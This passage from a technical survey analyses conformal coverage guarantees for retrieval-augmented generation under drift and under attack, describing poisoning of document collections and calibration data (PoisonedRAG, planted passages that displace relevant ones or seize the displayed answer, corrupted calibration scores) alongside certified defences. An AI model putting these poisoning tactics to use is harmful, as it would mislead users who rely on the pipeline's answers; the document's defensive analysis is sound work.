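Claim filters are vulnerable to extra false claims because their calibration score is the score of an answer's highest-scoring false claim, which extra false claims can only raise. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones written by a language model. Factuality, the share of answers without a false claim, dropped sharply, below the target. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were replaced, replacing the same proportion in the calibration answers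 brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers came out empty. Replacing only 10% in the calibration answers left factuality far below the target. The experiment put false claims directly into the answers, so it does not measure how often irrelevant passages lead a generator to write them.

### When the relevant passage is missing

No threshold can keep a passage that is not in the pool. Giving missing passages an infinite score during calibration accounts for the miss rate at that time, but not for a later rise. Suppose the relevant passage was missing for 4% of calibration questions and overall coverage was 90%. The threshold then keeps the relevant passage for 0.90/0.96, or 93.75%, of the questions whose pool contains it. If the miss rate later rises to 12% while the threshold and the scores of the remaining passages stay the same, coverage falls to 0.88 × 93.75%, or 82.5%.

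Jenkins and Cardei ran a small live test of their method in this situation. They rephrased 60 VitaminC claims as questions, and BM25 retrieved the top eight passages for each from a collection of 15,000. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers and split them into 194 claims. They kept the thresholds from the VitaminC calibration at α = 0.10, and a separate language model labelled which passages supported or refuted each claim.

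The search found no supporting passage for 176 of the 194 claims. The guarantee did not apply to these, but the system still marked 54.5% of them as supported. It also never abstained on the 142 claims for which the pool contained neither supporting nor refuting evidence. When evidence was present, the sets met the guarantee, including a supporting passage for 17 of 18 claims and a refuting one for 35 of 36, although 17 of 18 is compatible with a true rate between 74% and 99%.

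Much of this follows from the abstention rule, which requires both sets to be empty. With a support cutoff of about 8% and eight passages, at least one passage will usually enter one of the sets. The low cutoff that keeps the system from missing evidence also makes it accept passages that are not evidence.

On FEVER, the other fact-checking dataset, the support cutoff was about 60%. With this stricter cutoff, the system abstained on 73% of the claims that had no evidence, but it kept a supporting passage for only 83.3% of claims, well below the 90% target.

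The claims were also unusual, as 170 of the 194 were remarks about context missing from the passages. A builder could treat such remarks as "I do not know" before any scoring. Requiring one side to win by a larger margin is less dependable. On the main VitaminC test, it raised accuracy among the decided claims from 90.1% to 92.9% with a strong scorer, but lowered it from 51.6% to 36.3% with a weak one, which was wrong more often when its margins were largest. If abstention matters, the builder has to calibrate it on questions whose evidence is missing, much as Li and colleagues calibrate "I do not know" on unanswerable questions.

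### When the data or the pipeline change

Coverage at a threshold t is the share of questions whose correct candidate scores at or below t. *Continual Calibration* (2026), which studies language models that receive further training, therefore expresses the change in coverage as the difference between the old and new shares at t. Changes elsewhere in the score distribution do no harm, but a small change near t can reduce coverage a lot. Coverage can also collapse before accuracy does, so unchanged accuracy after a generator update doesn't show that the guarantee still holds.

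Jenkins and Cardei show how badly a threshold can travel. The table gives the coverage of their supporting sets at a 90% target.

| Calibrated on | Tested on VitaminC | Tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 91.9% | 93.5% |
| FEVER | 77.9% | 83.3% |

The stricter FEVER threshold excludes many VitaminC passages. The looser VitaminC threshold exceeds the coverage target on FEVER, but probably produces larger sets than necessary.

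The 83.3% is more puzzling, because the calibration and test claims both came from FEVER. The refuting sets did worse, with coverage of 81.5% at a 90% target and 67.3% at an 80% target, the largest shortfall in the study at 12.7 points. Jenkins and Cardei attribute the low coverage to differences between Wikipedia pages. When they shuffled the data, support coverage averaged 88.6% over five draws, close enough to 90% that the gap could be chance, but refuting coverage averaged only 83.6%.

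Another possible cause is that the scorer's training data included FEVER. If the scorer was trained on some of the calibration claims, their scores would look better than those of new claims, and the threshold would be too strict. Repeating the FEVER test with a scorer that was not trained on the dataset would show whether this was the cause.

They also tried recalibrating by group. They grouped claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page name and gave each group with at least 30 calibration claims its own threshold. The other groups kept the shared threshold.

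| Target | Support coverage, one threshold | Support coverage, thresholds by group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 74.7% | 78.5% |

This recovered most of the shortfall at the 95% target and about half of it at 90%. Some of the gain is probably an artefact of small groups, because a group of 30 claims covers 96.8% on average at a 95% target, whatever the letter, as with Rehman and Yeh's 30 calibration questions. Jenkins and Cardei chose this repair after seeing the shortfall, present it as exploratory, and did not apply it to the refuting sets. A builder should choose the groups in advance, by something likely to affect difficulty, such as topic or document source.

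### What theory says about retrieval

Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retrieval lowers the upper bound on a pipeline's average loss. Their theorem covers a one-layer transformer that reads each retrieved example as a single token. The retriever must score matching examples (those with the same meaning as the query) higher on average than others, with limited variance, and the collection must be large. The model's own predictions must also be better than chance. Let n be the number of calibration examples, N the number of retrieved examples and g the gain in accuracy that the theory attributes to retrieval. For a large enough collection, the bound with retrieval is lower than the bound without it with probability at least

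1 − exp(−2ng²) − 25/(16N).

With n = 300, N = 15 and a gain of ten percentage points, this is about 89%. With a gain of five points, it is 67%. If the pipeline retrieves only one example, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

Two of the conditions conflict as published. The theorem requires N > 2/d, where d is the smallest share of the model's attention that any matching example receives. With N = 15 retrieved examples, each matching example must get more than 2/15 of the attention, and since the shares add up to 1, at most seven examples can match. But under the same theory, about 90% of the examples retrieved from a large collection should match, or 13 to 14 of the 15. A condition on the total attention that matching examples receive might be enough, but it would need its own proof.

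Even with a repaired condition, the theorem would be weak evidence about a production system. Real models have dozens of layers, process passages of hundreds of tokens, and can draw a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage. The experiments of Kang and colleagues with a Llama model are better evidence, though the retrieved texts were only examples to imitate. The ODEX results show that retrieval can also fail to help. Running the calibration questions with and without retrieval shows whether it helps a particular pipeline.

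Their other main result bounds the loss when live data differ from calibration data by at most a Hellinger distance ρ. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With unlimited calibration data, an average loss R and a standard deviation of the loss σ, the bound is

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × σ.

Suppose a medical help desk has a 10% error rate, so σ = 0.3, and 20% of its questions are about rare drugs. If that share rises to 30% and nothing else changes, ρ is 0.08 and the bound is 18%. If it rises to 50%, ρ is 0.23 and the bound is 37%. A finite calibration set makes the bound looser. At ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 35% with 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, compared with 20% with unlimited data.

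These figures are high because the bound allows for the worst change at that distance. In tests by Kang and colleagues, who created the change by reweighting examples, the bound stayed above the measured loss, rose steadily with ρ and remained informative up to a ρ of about 0.2. They could compute ρ because they had chosen the weights, but an operator usually can't compute it. Comparing the topic mix before and after gives only a minimum for ρ, since the questions within each topic may have changed too.

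Another theorem, which assumes the same simplified transformer, extends the benefit of retrieval to changed data. The weight on the retriever's variance term increases with ρ, by a factor of about 2.8 at ρ = 0.1.

### Checks on fresh questions

The most direct check is to label a sample of recent questions and count how often the deployed threshold misses. Suppose the target is 90% and the builder labels 200 questions a month. If coverage is still 90%, only about 4% of samples will have 28 or more misses, so 28 is a reasonable alarm level. If coverage has fallen to 85%, the alarm goes off about 70% of the time. Over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%, so a second sample is worth drawing before an expensive recalibration.

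Sorting the misses into absent passages and badly scored ones shows whether the retriever needs work or only the threshold. The overall count can hide low coverage in one topic, so the builder should also split it by topic and date. Measured coverage will vary between small groups by chance alone. With 40 questions, a topic whose true coverage is 90% will often have measured coverage anywhere from 80% to 100%. Jenkins and Cardei measured support coverage from 83.0% to 96.3% across 13 groups of Wikipedia pages in VitaminC, and attributed most of the spread to sampling.

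Some changes require recalibration without waiting for an alarm.

| Change | Likely effect | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New documents in the index | More distractors, and relevant passages may drop out of the pool | Count missing passages, and recalibrate if scores depend on rank or passages share a prompt |
| Deleted or rewritten documents | Relevant passages disappear and labels go out of date | Relabel the affected questions, then recalibrate |
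| New embedding model or reranker | Every passage score changes | Recompute the passage threshold, and the answer threshold if passages share a prompt |
| New generator or prompt | Confidence in the answers changes | Recompute the answer threshold |
| Different mix of questions | Coverage moves towards that of the growing topics | Use a threshold for each topic, or weights |

When the pipeline serves several kinds of task, each needs its own calibration questions. *Continual Calibration* proves that a threshold computed from pooled tasks guarantees coverage only for the mixture, and that coverage on a single task can fall below the target by as much as that task's data differ from the mixture. The calibration questions must also stay out of any later fine-tuning data.

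### Weighted calibration and running updates

If only the mix of questions has changed, reweighting the calibration questions can correct the threshold without new labels. The help desk calibrated on 240 questions about common drugs and 60 about rare ones. Its threshold covers 93% of the common group and 78% of the rare group, or 90% overall. If questions about rare drugs grow to half of the traffic, coverage drops to 85.5%.

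Each calibration question gets a weight equal to its group's share of live traffic divided by its share of the calibration set. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for common drugs and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rare ones. The new threshold is the lowest score such that calibration questions scoring at or below it account for at least 90% of the total weight, including the new question's weight. Uneven weights make the threshold less stable. Here, the 300 weighted questions give a threshold about as stable as 192 equally weighted ones would.

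As *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains, the method is valid if the weights are right. The method also assumes that the pipeline treats each kind of question as it did before, so it can't correct for a new index or generator. Real questions rarely fall into two groups, so the weights usually have to be estimated with a model. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from embeddings of the prompts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its coverage was more reliable than that of ordinary conformal prediction when the subjects changed. A builder who cannot describe the change but expects it to be gradual can instead give recent questions more weight. Coverage is then only approximate, and the error depends on the speed of the drift and the choice of weights.

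If the operator learns soon after each answer whether it was right, the allowed error itself can move. Adaptive conformal inference updates it after every question:

α_next = α_now + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working value from 0.100 to 0.082, which loosens the next set, and each success raises it by 0.002. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles near 10%.

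*Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of AI agents, tested this on language-model conversations. A fixed threshold set on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, above the 90% target, and the updates brought coverage to 90.0%. The fixed threshold was too loose for long conversations, which is easy to overlook because the only symptom is unnecessarily large sets. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds a test that detects changes in the distribution.

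Most RAG systems don't get this feedback. Users seldom report whether an answer was right, and those who do are more likely to have received a wrong one. Updating on complaints alone would push the working value down after nearly every report and make the sets far too large. A help desk could instead have a reviewer check a random sample of answers each day and update only on those results.

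## Checking the guarantee when passages or calibration data are poisoned

Irrelevant passages reach a pipeline by chance, so a builder can include similar ones in the calibration pools. But an attacker can study the system's behavior and then plant passages that may be unlike anything in the calibration data.

The attacker can poison the documents that the system searches when answering, such as a public wiki, an indexed website or a shared company folder. The attacker can also poison the calibration set, where a wrong reference answer or passage label changes the scores used to set the threshold. The bounds below assume that the attacker can add passages and corrupt some calibration examples, but can't alter the models, the code or the stored thresholds.

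### What planted passages can do

To succeed, a planted passage has to be retrieved for the target question and then lead the generator to the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five passages for each of 100 target questions per dataset, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The pipeline retrieved five passages per question and used PaLM 2 as its generator. It gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% of them correctly, respectively.

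On HotpotQA, nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted, so the prompt contained almost no genuine ones. When the pipeline retrieved more than five passages, the prompt included more genuine ones and the attack succeeded less often.

These success rates count only the cases where the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, so they can understate the damage to coverage. In one comparison on Natural Questions, planted texts that supported no particular answer filled all five retrieval places but produced the chosen answer for only 3% of questions. They still displaced the relevant passage, so a passage guarantee would have failed on every attacked question.

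*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study planted documents that are harder for filters to tell from genuine ones. Defences that cluster documents and discard suspicious groups lowered the attack's success, but they also made the pipeline much less useful on questions that depend on retrieval.

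Any such filter should be part of the frozen pipeline before calibration, because it can also delete the relevant passage. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that retrieves ten documents instead of five and then filters them. It reports the share of poisoned documents removed and the share of benign ones removed by mistake. A builder needs the second figure to know how the filter affects coverage. *GuardRAG*'s default generator is Llama-2-13B, so even recent results may be a poor guide to current models.

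### When planted passages push out the relevant one

Suppose the relevant passage has rank r in the clean collection and the pipeline keeps the top K passages as its pool. If m planted passages outrank it, its rank becomes r + m, so it stays in the pool only if

m ≤ K − r.

With K = 20, a passage at rank r = 3 is still retrieved after 17 planted passages rank above it, because it only falls to rank 20. An 18th moves it to rank 21 and out of the retrieved set. With K = 5, as in the main PoisonedRAG experiments, five planted passages can remove even the top-ranked passage.

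Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, use the same fact to count the genuine passages that must remain in the list. Planting m passages can remove only the bottom m genuine ones, so the top K − m stay whatever the attacker writes.

A builder can include this margin in the calibration. A calibration question gets an infinite score if its relevant passage ranks below K − m in the clean collection, as if the passage were missing. With K = 20 and m = 5, a relevant passage ranked 16th or worse counts as a miss. The threshold then gives the usual coverage on new questions even when the attacker plants up to five passages for each. If too many relevant passages rank 16th to 20th, the builder can retrieve 25 passages instead of 20 so that those ranks no longer count as misses. TRAQ then samples up to 150 more answers per question.

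The margin protects the passage set only if each passage's score does not depend on the other passages. It does not protect against an attacker who rewrites or deletes the relevant passage. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

Poisoned documents may do less damage by pushing the labelled passage out of the prompt than by misleading the generator. *RAGuard* (2026) tested a retriever on Natural Questions with 10% poisoning. The labelled passage appeared in the top five for 25.9% of questions, compared with 28.2% in the clean collection. For 10.1% of questions, a poisoned document both outranked the labelled passage and misled the generator. The 2.3-point drop in retrieval is too small to account for all of these questions. In the rest, the labelled passage was either still in the prompt or already outside the top five before poisoning,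 which was common with so weak a retriever.

### Separate answers and merged prompts

TRAQ generates answers from each retrieved passage separately and returns their union. Planted passages add answers to the union, but they don't change the answers from the relevant passage, because its prompt contains no other passage. If the pipeline keeps the relevant passage and a correct answer from it, the final set includes that answer.

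The attacker can still add false answers to the set. With a threshold of 6 samples out of 30, one passage can contribute up to five answers, so five planted passages can add 25 false names to the set for the question about Judy Garland's co-star. The set would still contain James Mason, but a reader would have to pick him out from the false names.

The last step of TRAQ can weaken this protection because its word-overlap rule can merge long answers that name different people into one cluster. If the system then displays one answer per cluster, a planted answer can appear in place of the correct one. Displaying every distinct answer in a cluster prevents this but makes the list longer.

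A single threshold on the final answers gives the same protection if each answer is scored by its highest confidence across passages, because planted passages can only raise that maximum. Averaging the confidence over passages, as REPLUG does with its probabilities, does not give this protection.

When the retrieved passages are merged into one prompt, other passages can push the correct answer below the threshold even if the relevant passage is present, and an attacker can write a passage to do this. Calibrating on the merged pipeline doesn't protect against this attack, because the calibration prompts contained no planted passages.

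The guarantee also covers only the set, not the single answer the system displays. If the system displays the answer with the highest confidence, a planted passage that yields Clark Gable in all 30 samples beats Mason, who appears in 24. A vote among passages also fails when five planted passages outnumber one relevant passage. The set can therefore keep its 90% coverage while the attacker controls the displayed answer for every target question.

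### Defences that certify one answer

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, has the generator answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers into one so that each passage has limited influence. For some questions, this makes it possible to prove that no attack of a given size changes the final answer.

Multiple choice is the simplest case, because each passage can be counted as a vote for one option. Suppose the pipeline retrieves ten passages and the attacker may plant one. The top nine genuine passages remain in the retrieved set. If five of them support one option and three support the next, the planted passage can only reduce the lead from two to one, so the winner stays the same. In general, the answer is certified when the lead among the remaining genuine passages exceeds the number of planted ones.

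For free-text answers, RobustRAG counts votes by keyword. It extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count passes a cutoff. The model then answers from those keywords alone. To certify a question, RobustRAG sorts the keywords into those that always pass the cutoff, those that never can, and those that pass only if the attacker adds to their count. It runs the model on every set of keywords that the attacker could produce and certifies the question if all the resulting answers are correct.

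With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. With five of the ten passages corrupted, they could certify none of the questions. The separate calls and the combining step made the pipeline 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

Each certificate applies to a question whose reference answer is known, so it doesn't cover new questions. A builder can get a guarantee for new questions by treating the calibration questions as a random sample. If 38 of 100 are certified, the binomial distribution gives 95% confidence that at least about 30% of similar questions would survive the attack, which is a valid guarantee but far below 90%.

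*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts from separate answers. A language inference model marks pairs of answers that contradict each other, and the method keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The generator then answers from that group. The table gives accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, when one of ten documents contained instructions meant to hijack the model.

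| Generator | Method | No attack | Top document corrupted | Tenth document corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | One merged prompt | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | Xiang and colleagues, keywords | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Shen and colleagues | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | One merged prompt | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Xiang and colleagues, keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% |
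| GPT-4o-mini | Shen and colleagues | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Under attack, both defences lost much less accuracy than the merged prompt, and Shen and colleagues' method also lost little accuracy when there was no attack. These results are for particular attacks, and a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

Shen and colleagues also prove that if the attacker corrupts at most a fifth of the documents, the chosen group contains no corrupted document with probability approaching 1 as the number of documents grows. The proof requires the inference model to have low error rates. With ten documents, two of them corrupted, the model must find false contradictions between honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. At that limit, it can miss contradictions between honest and corrupted answers at most about 14% of the time.

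The model they use gets about 9% of ordinary benchmark pairs wrong and 30% of deliberately hard ones. Those benchmarks don't measure contradictions between short answers, but they suggest that the conditions may not hold in practice. With 20 documents, the first limit tightens to about 3%.

The largest group of consistent passages may be the wrong one even without an attack. Genuine passages about the 1954 and 1976 versions of *A Star Is Born* name different co-stars, so three passages about the 1976 film would outvote one cast list from the 1954 film. Voting defences need useful passages to outnumber planted ones, whereas a union of separate answers needs only one relevant passage to remain.

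*PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined retrieved text, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for one of its two retrieval-stage defences to be robust. Neither result gives the probability that an answer is correct.

### When the attacker targets some of the questions

A pipeline without these protections can still have a coverage floor if the attacker reaches only some questions. Here e is the share of questions whose outcome the planted passages can change. The pipeline treats every other question as it would in a clean collection, so

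P(success) ≥ P(the clean pipeline succeeds and the question is not attacked) ≥ 1 − α − e.

With α = 0.10 and a fraction e = 0.05 of questions attacked, coverage over all questions is at least 85%. If the attacker picks questions without regard to difficulty, the lower bound is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Coverage on the attacked questions may be zero.

The builder can keep 90% coverage overall with 2% of questions under attack by calibrating at α = 0.08. This doesn't help the people whose questions the attacker chose, because it raises coverage only on the other questions.

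An attack on a narrow topic barely lowers overall coverage. Suppose 0.5% of a medical help desk's questions concern one drug and the attacker poisons all of them. Guaranteed coverage drops only from 90% to 89.5%, yet everyone who asks about that drug could get a set of wrong answers. A monthly check of 200 random questions would include no question about the drug in 37% of months. To find such an attack, the operator would have to sample questions on high-risk topics separately.

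If the calibration includes a margin for m planted passages and the pipeline answers from each passage separately, e needs to include only the questions for which the attacker plants more than m passages or changes the relevant passage.

### When the attacker corrupts calibration scores

An attacker who wants lower coverage has to make the calibration questions look easier than live ones, so that the threshold comes out too strict. Suppose the attacker changes k of the n calibration scores in any way. This moves the threshold by at most k places in the clean ranking. If j = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is the usual rank, the corrupted threshold is at least as high as the clean score at rank j − k, and

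coverage ≥ (j − k)/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α − k/(n + 1).

With n = 300, α = 0.10 and k = 15, the usual rank is 271, but poisoning can lower the threshold to the clean score at rank 256. Coverage is then at least 256/301, or 85.0%. The worst case happens when the attacker finds 15 of the worst-scoring calibration questions and gives them very good scores.

If the corrupted examples are a random 15 of the 300, the other 285 remain exchangeable with a new question. Even if all 15 corrupted scores fall below the rest, the threshold is the 256th smallest of the 285 clean scores, so coverage is at least 256/286, or 89.5%. Which examples the attacker can change therefore matters more than how far they can change the scores. A builder can get closer to this milder case by drawing the calibration questions at random from a larger labelled pool after the attacker has acted.

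The attacker can also make the sets useless. Making 30 of the 300 scores infinite is enough to make the threshold infinite, so the pipeline keeps every candidate.

A builder who expects up to k corrupted scores can use rank j + k instead of j. For k = 14, rank 285 guarantees at least 90% coverage however the attacker changes the scores. For k = 15, the rank is 286, but an attacker who makes 15 scores infinite leaves only 285 finite ones, so the threshold becomes infinite. A set of 300 questions can therefore tolerate at most 14 corrupted scores at this target without that risk, and fewer if some clean scores are already infinite.

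The count refers to scores, and one bad document can affect several of them. In a merged-prompt pipeline, a planted passage changes the score of every calibration question that retrieves it. In TRAQ, the answer scores come only from the relevant passage, so planted passages in the collection don't affect them unless a labeller mistakes one for the relevant passage.

Careless labelling can have similar effects. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that wrong calibration labels can raise or lower coverage, depending on how the scores are distributed. If the wrong labels usually score badly, the threshold loosens and the sets grow. If a language model does the labelling and makes the same mistakes as the generator, the wrong answers probably score well, which makes the threshold too strict. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and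 colleagues, 2024) analyses calibration scores of which a small fraction come from a different distribution. This is closer to random errors than to a deliberate attack. The paper also proposes a correction for classification.

### Conformal methods built for poisoned data

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an adversary who perturbs calibration examples to reduce coverage. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) also considers adding, deleting and relabeling examples, in both the training and calibration data. Its certificate applies to one input at a time and shows that poisoning cannot remove a class from that input's prediction set, or that it cannot add one.

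To handle poisoned calibration data, the method divides the examples into parts and computes a threshold from each. A class enters the final set only if it passes enough thresholds. With 22 parts and a 90% target, it has to pass at least 18. One poisoned example affects one part, so a class that passes all 22 thresholds stays in the set after four examples are poisoned, but a fifth could remove it. Keeping an absent class out is easier, because an attacker would have to change up to 18 parts to add it.

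They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 1,000 calibration images. With four poisoned calibration examples, more than 93% of the prediction sets were certain not to lose a class. With 15, more than 87% were certain not to gain one. Poisoned training data was much harder to defend against. With four poisoned training examples, just over 34% of the sets were certain not to lose a class, and the sets averaged 3.18 classes instead of 0.94.

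The certificate is useful for individual cases but gives a weak bound on overall coverage. If clean coverage is 90% and 7% of sets have no certificate, coverage under attack could be as low as 83%. The rank argument above guarantees 89.6% coverage for ordinary split conformal prediction with 1,000 calibration examples and four corrupted scores.

The coverage theorem for clean data is also flawed because its binomial calculation treats the 22 verdicts as independent. They all concern the same image, and an image that scores badly tends to fail many thresholds at once. If each part holds only nine examples, the smallest number allowed at a 90% target, coverage is about 84% for scores without ties. In the experiment, with about 45 images per part, measured coverage was 90.2%. A builder who adapts the method for answers should use large parts and check coverage on clean held-out questions.

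### Has anyone joined the pieces?

The closest published result comes from *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026). It covers systems in which several owners, such as hospitals, keep their own document collections. Each owner runs a node that retrieves from its collection and scores a fixed list of candidate answers, and a central hub combines the scores. Up to A of the K nodes may report anything, both during calibration and when a user asks a question. These can include nodes misled by instructions hidden in a document.

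The hub has no way to identify the honest nodes, so it considers every group of at least K − A nodes. For each group, it averages the scores on the calibration questions and computes the usual conformal threshold. It keeps a candidate answer if the answer's average score in at least one group passes that group's threshold. The honest nodes are one of these groups, and their threshold keeps the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, so the final set contains it with at least that probability. With 16 nodes and A = 2, the hub has 137 groups to check.

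If the probability that more than A nodes misbehave is ε, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε. For 16 nodes that each fail independently 2% of the time, ε is about 0.4%, so coverage is at least 89.6% when the target is 90%. This figure assumes independent failures, which would not hold if one attacker targeted several nodes.

Dubey and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores and on four multiple-choice datasets, three of them medical. It reached 90% coverage whenever the number of misbehaving nodes stayed within the declared limit. Simple ways of combining the scores often missed that target. When corrupt nodes reported low scores in calibration and high ones for live questions, five of seven common summaries fell short, one by more than 30 percentage points.

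The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers, poisoned calibration questions, or poisoned collections at honest nodes. A builder could count a source with planted documents as a misbehaving node, since the proof holds whatever such a node reports. But an attacker who can plant documents in more than A sources would exceed the limit on misbehaving nodes.

| Method | What it certifies | Main condition | Coverage for new questions under attack |
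|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | The answer to a particular question stays correct | A limited number of planted passages | No |
| Shen and colleagues | The chosen documents include no corrupted one, with high probability | At most a fifth corrupted, and few errors in finding contradictions | No |
| Scholten and Günnemann | A particular prediction set loses no class, or gains none | A limited number of poisoned examples | No, only on clean data |
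| Dubey and colleagues | The set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − α | At most A misbehaving nodes | Yes, for multiple choice |

No published method appears to give a single end-to-end coverage guarantee for open-ended answers when both the document collection and the calibration data may be poisoned. The bounds in this section can be combined into such a guarantee for a pipeline that answers from each passage separately. For each calibration question, the builder takes the larger of the rescaled retriever and generator scores, as in the corrected version of Kotte's method, and sets it to infinity if the relevant passage ranks below 15 in a pool of 20. With 300 questions, the threshold is the score at rank 281 instead of 271.

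If the attacker plants at most five passages per question and corrupts at most ten calibration scores, the answer set contains a correct answer for at least 271/301, or 90.0%, of questions. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't alter the tuning data or the relevant passages. It also requires a finite threshold, so at most 19 of the 300 calibration scores may be infinite, including any that the attacker makes infinite. A retriever that misses the relevant passage for a quarter of questions would exceed this limit before any attack. Even with a better retriever, the margins would make the answer sets larger.
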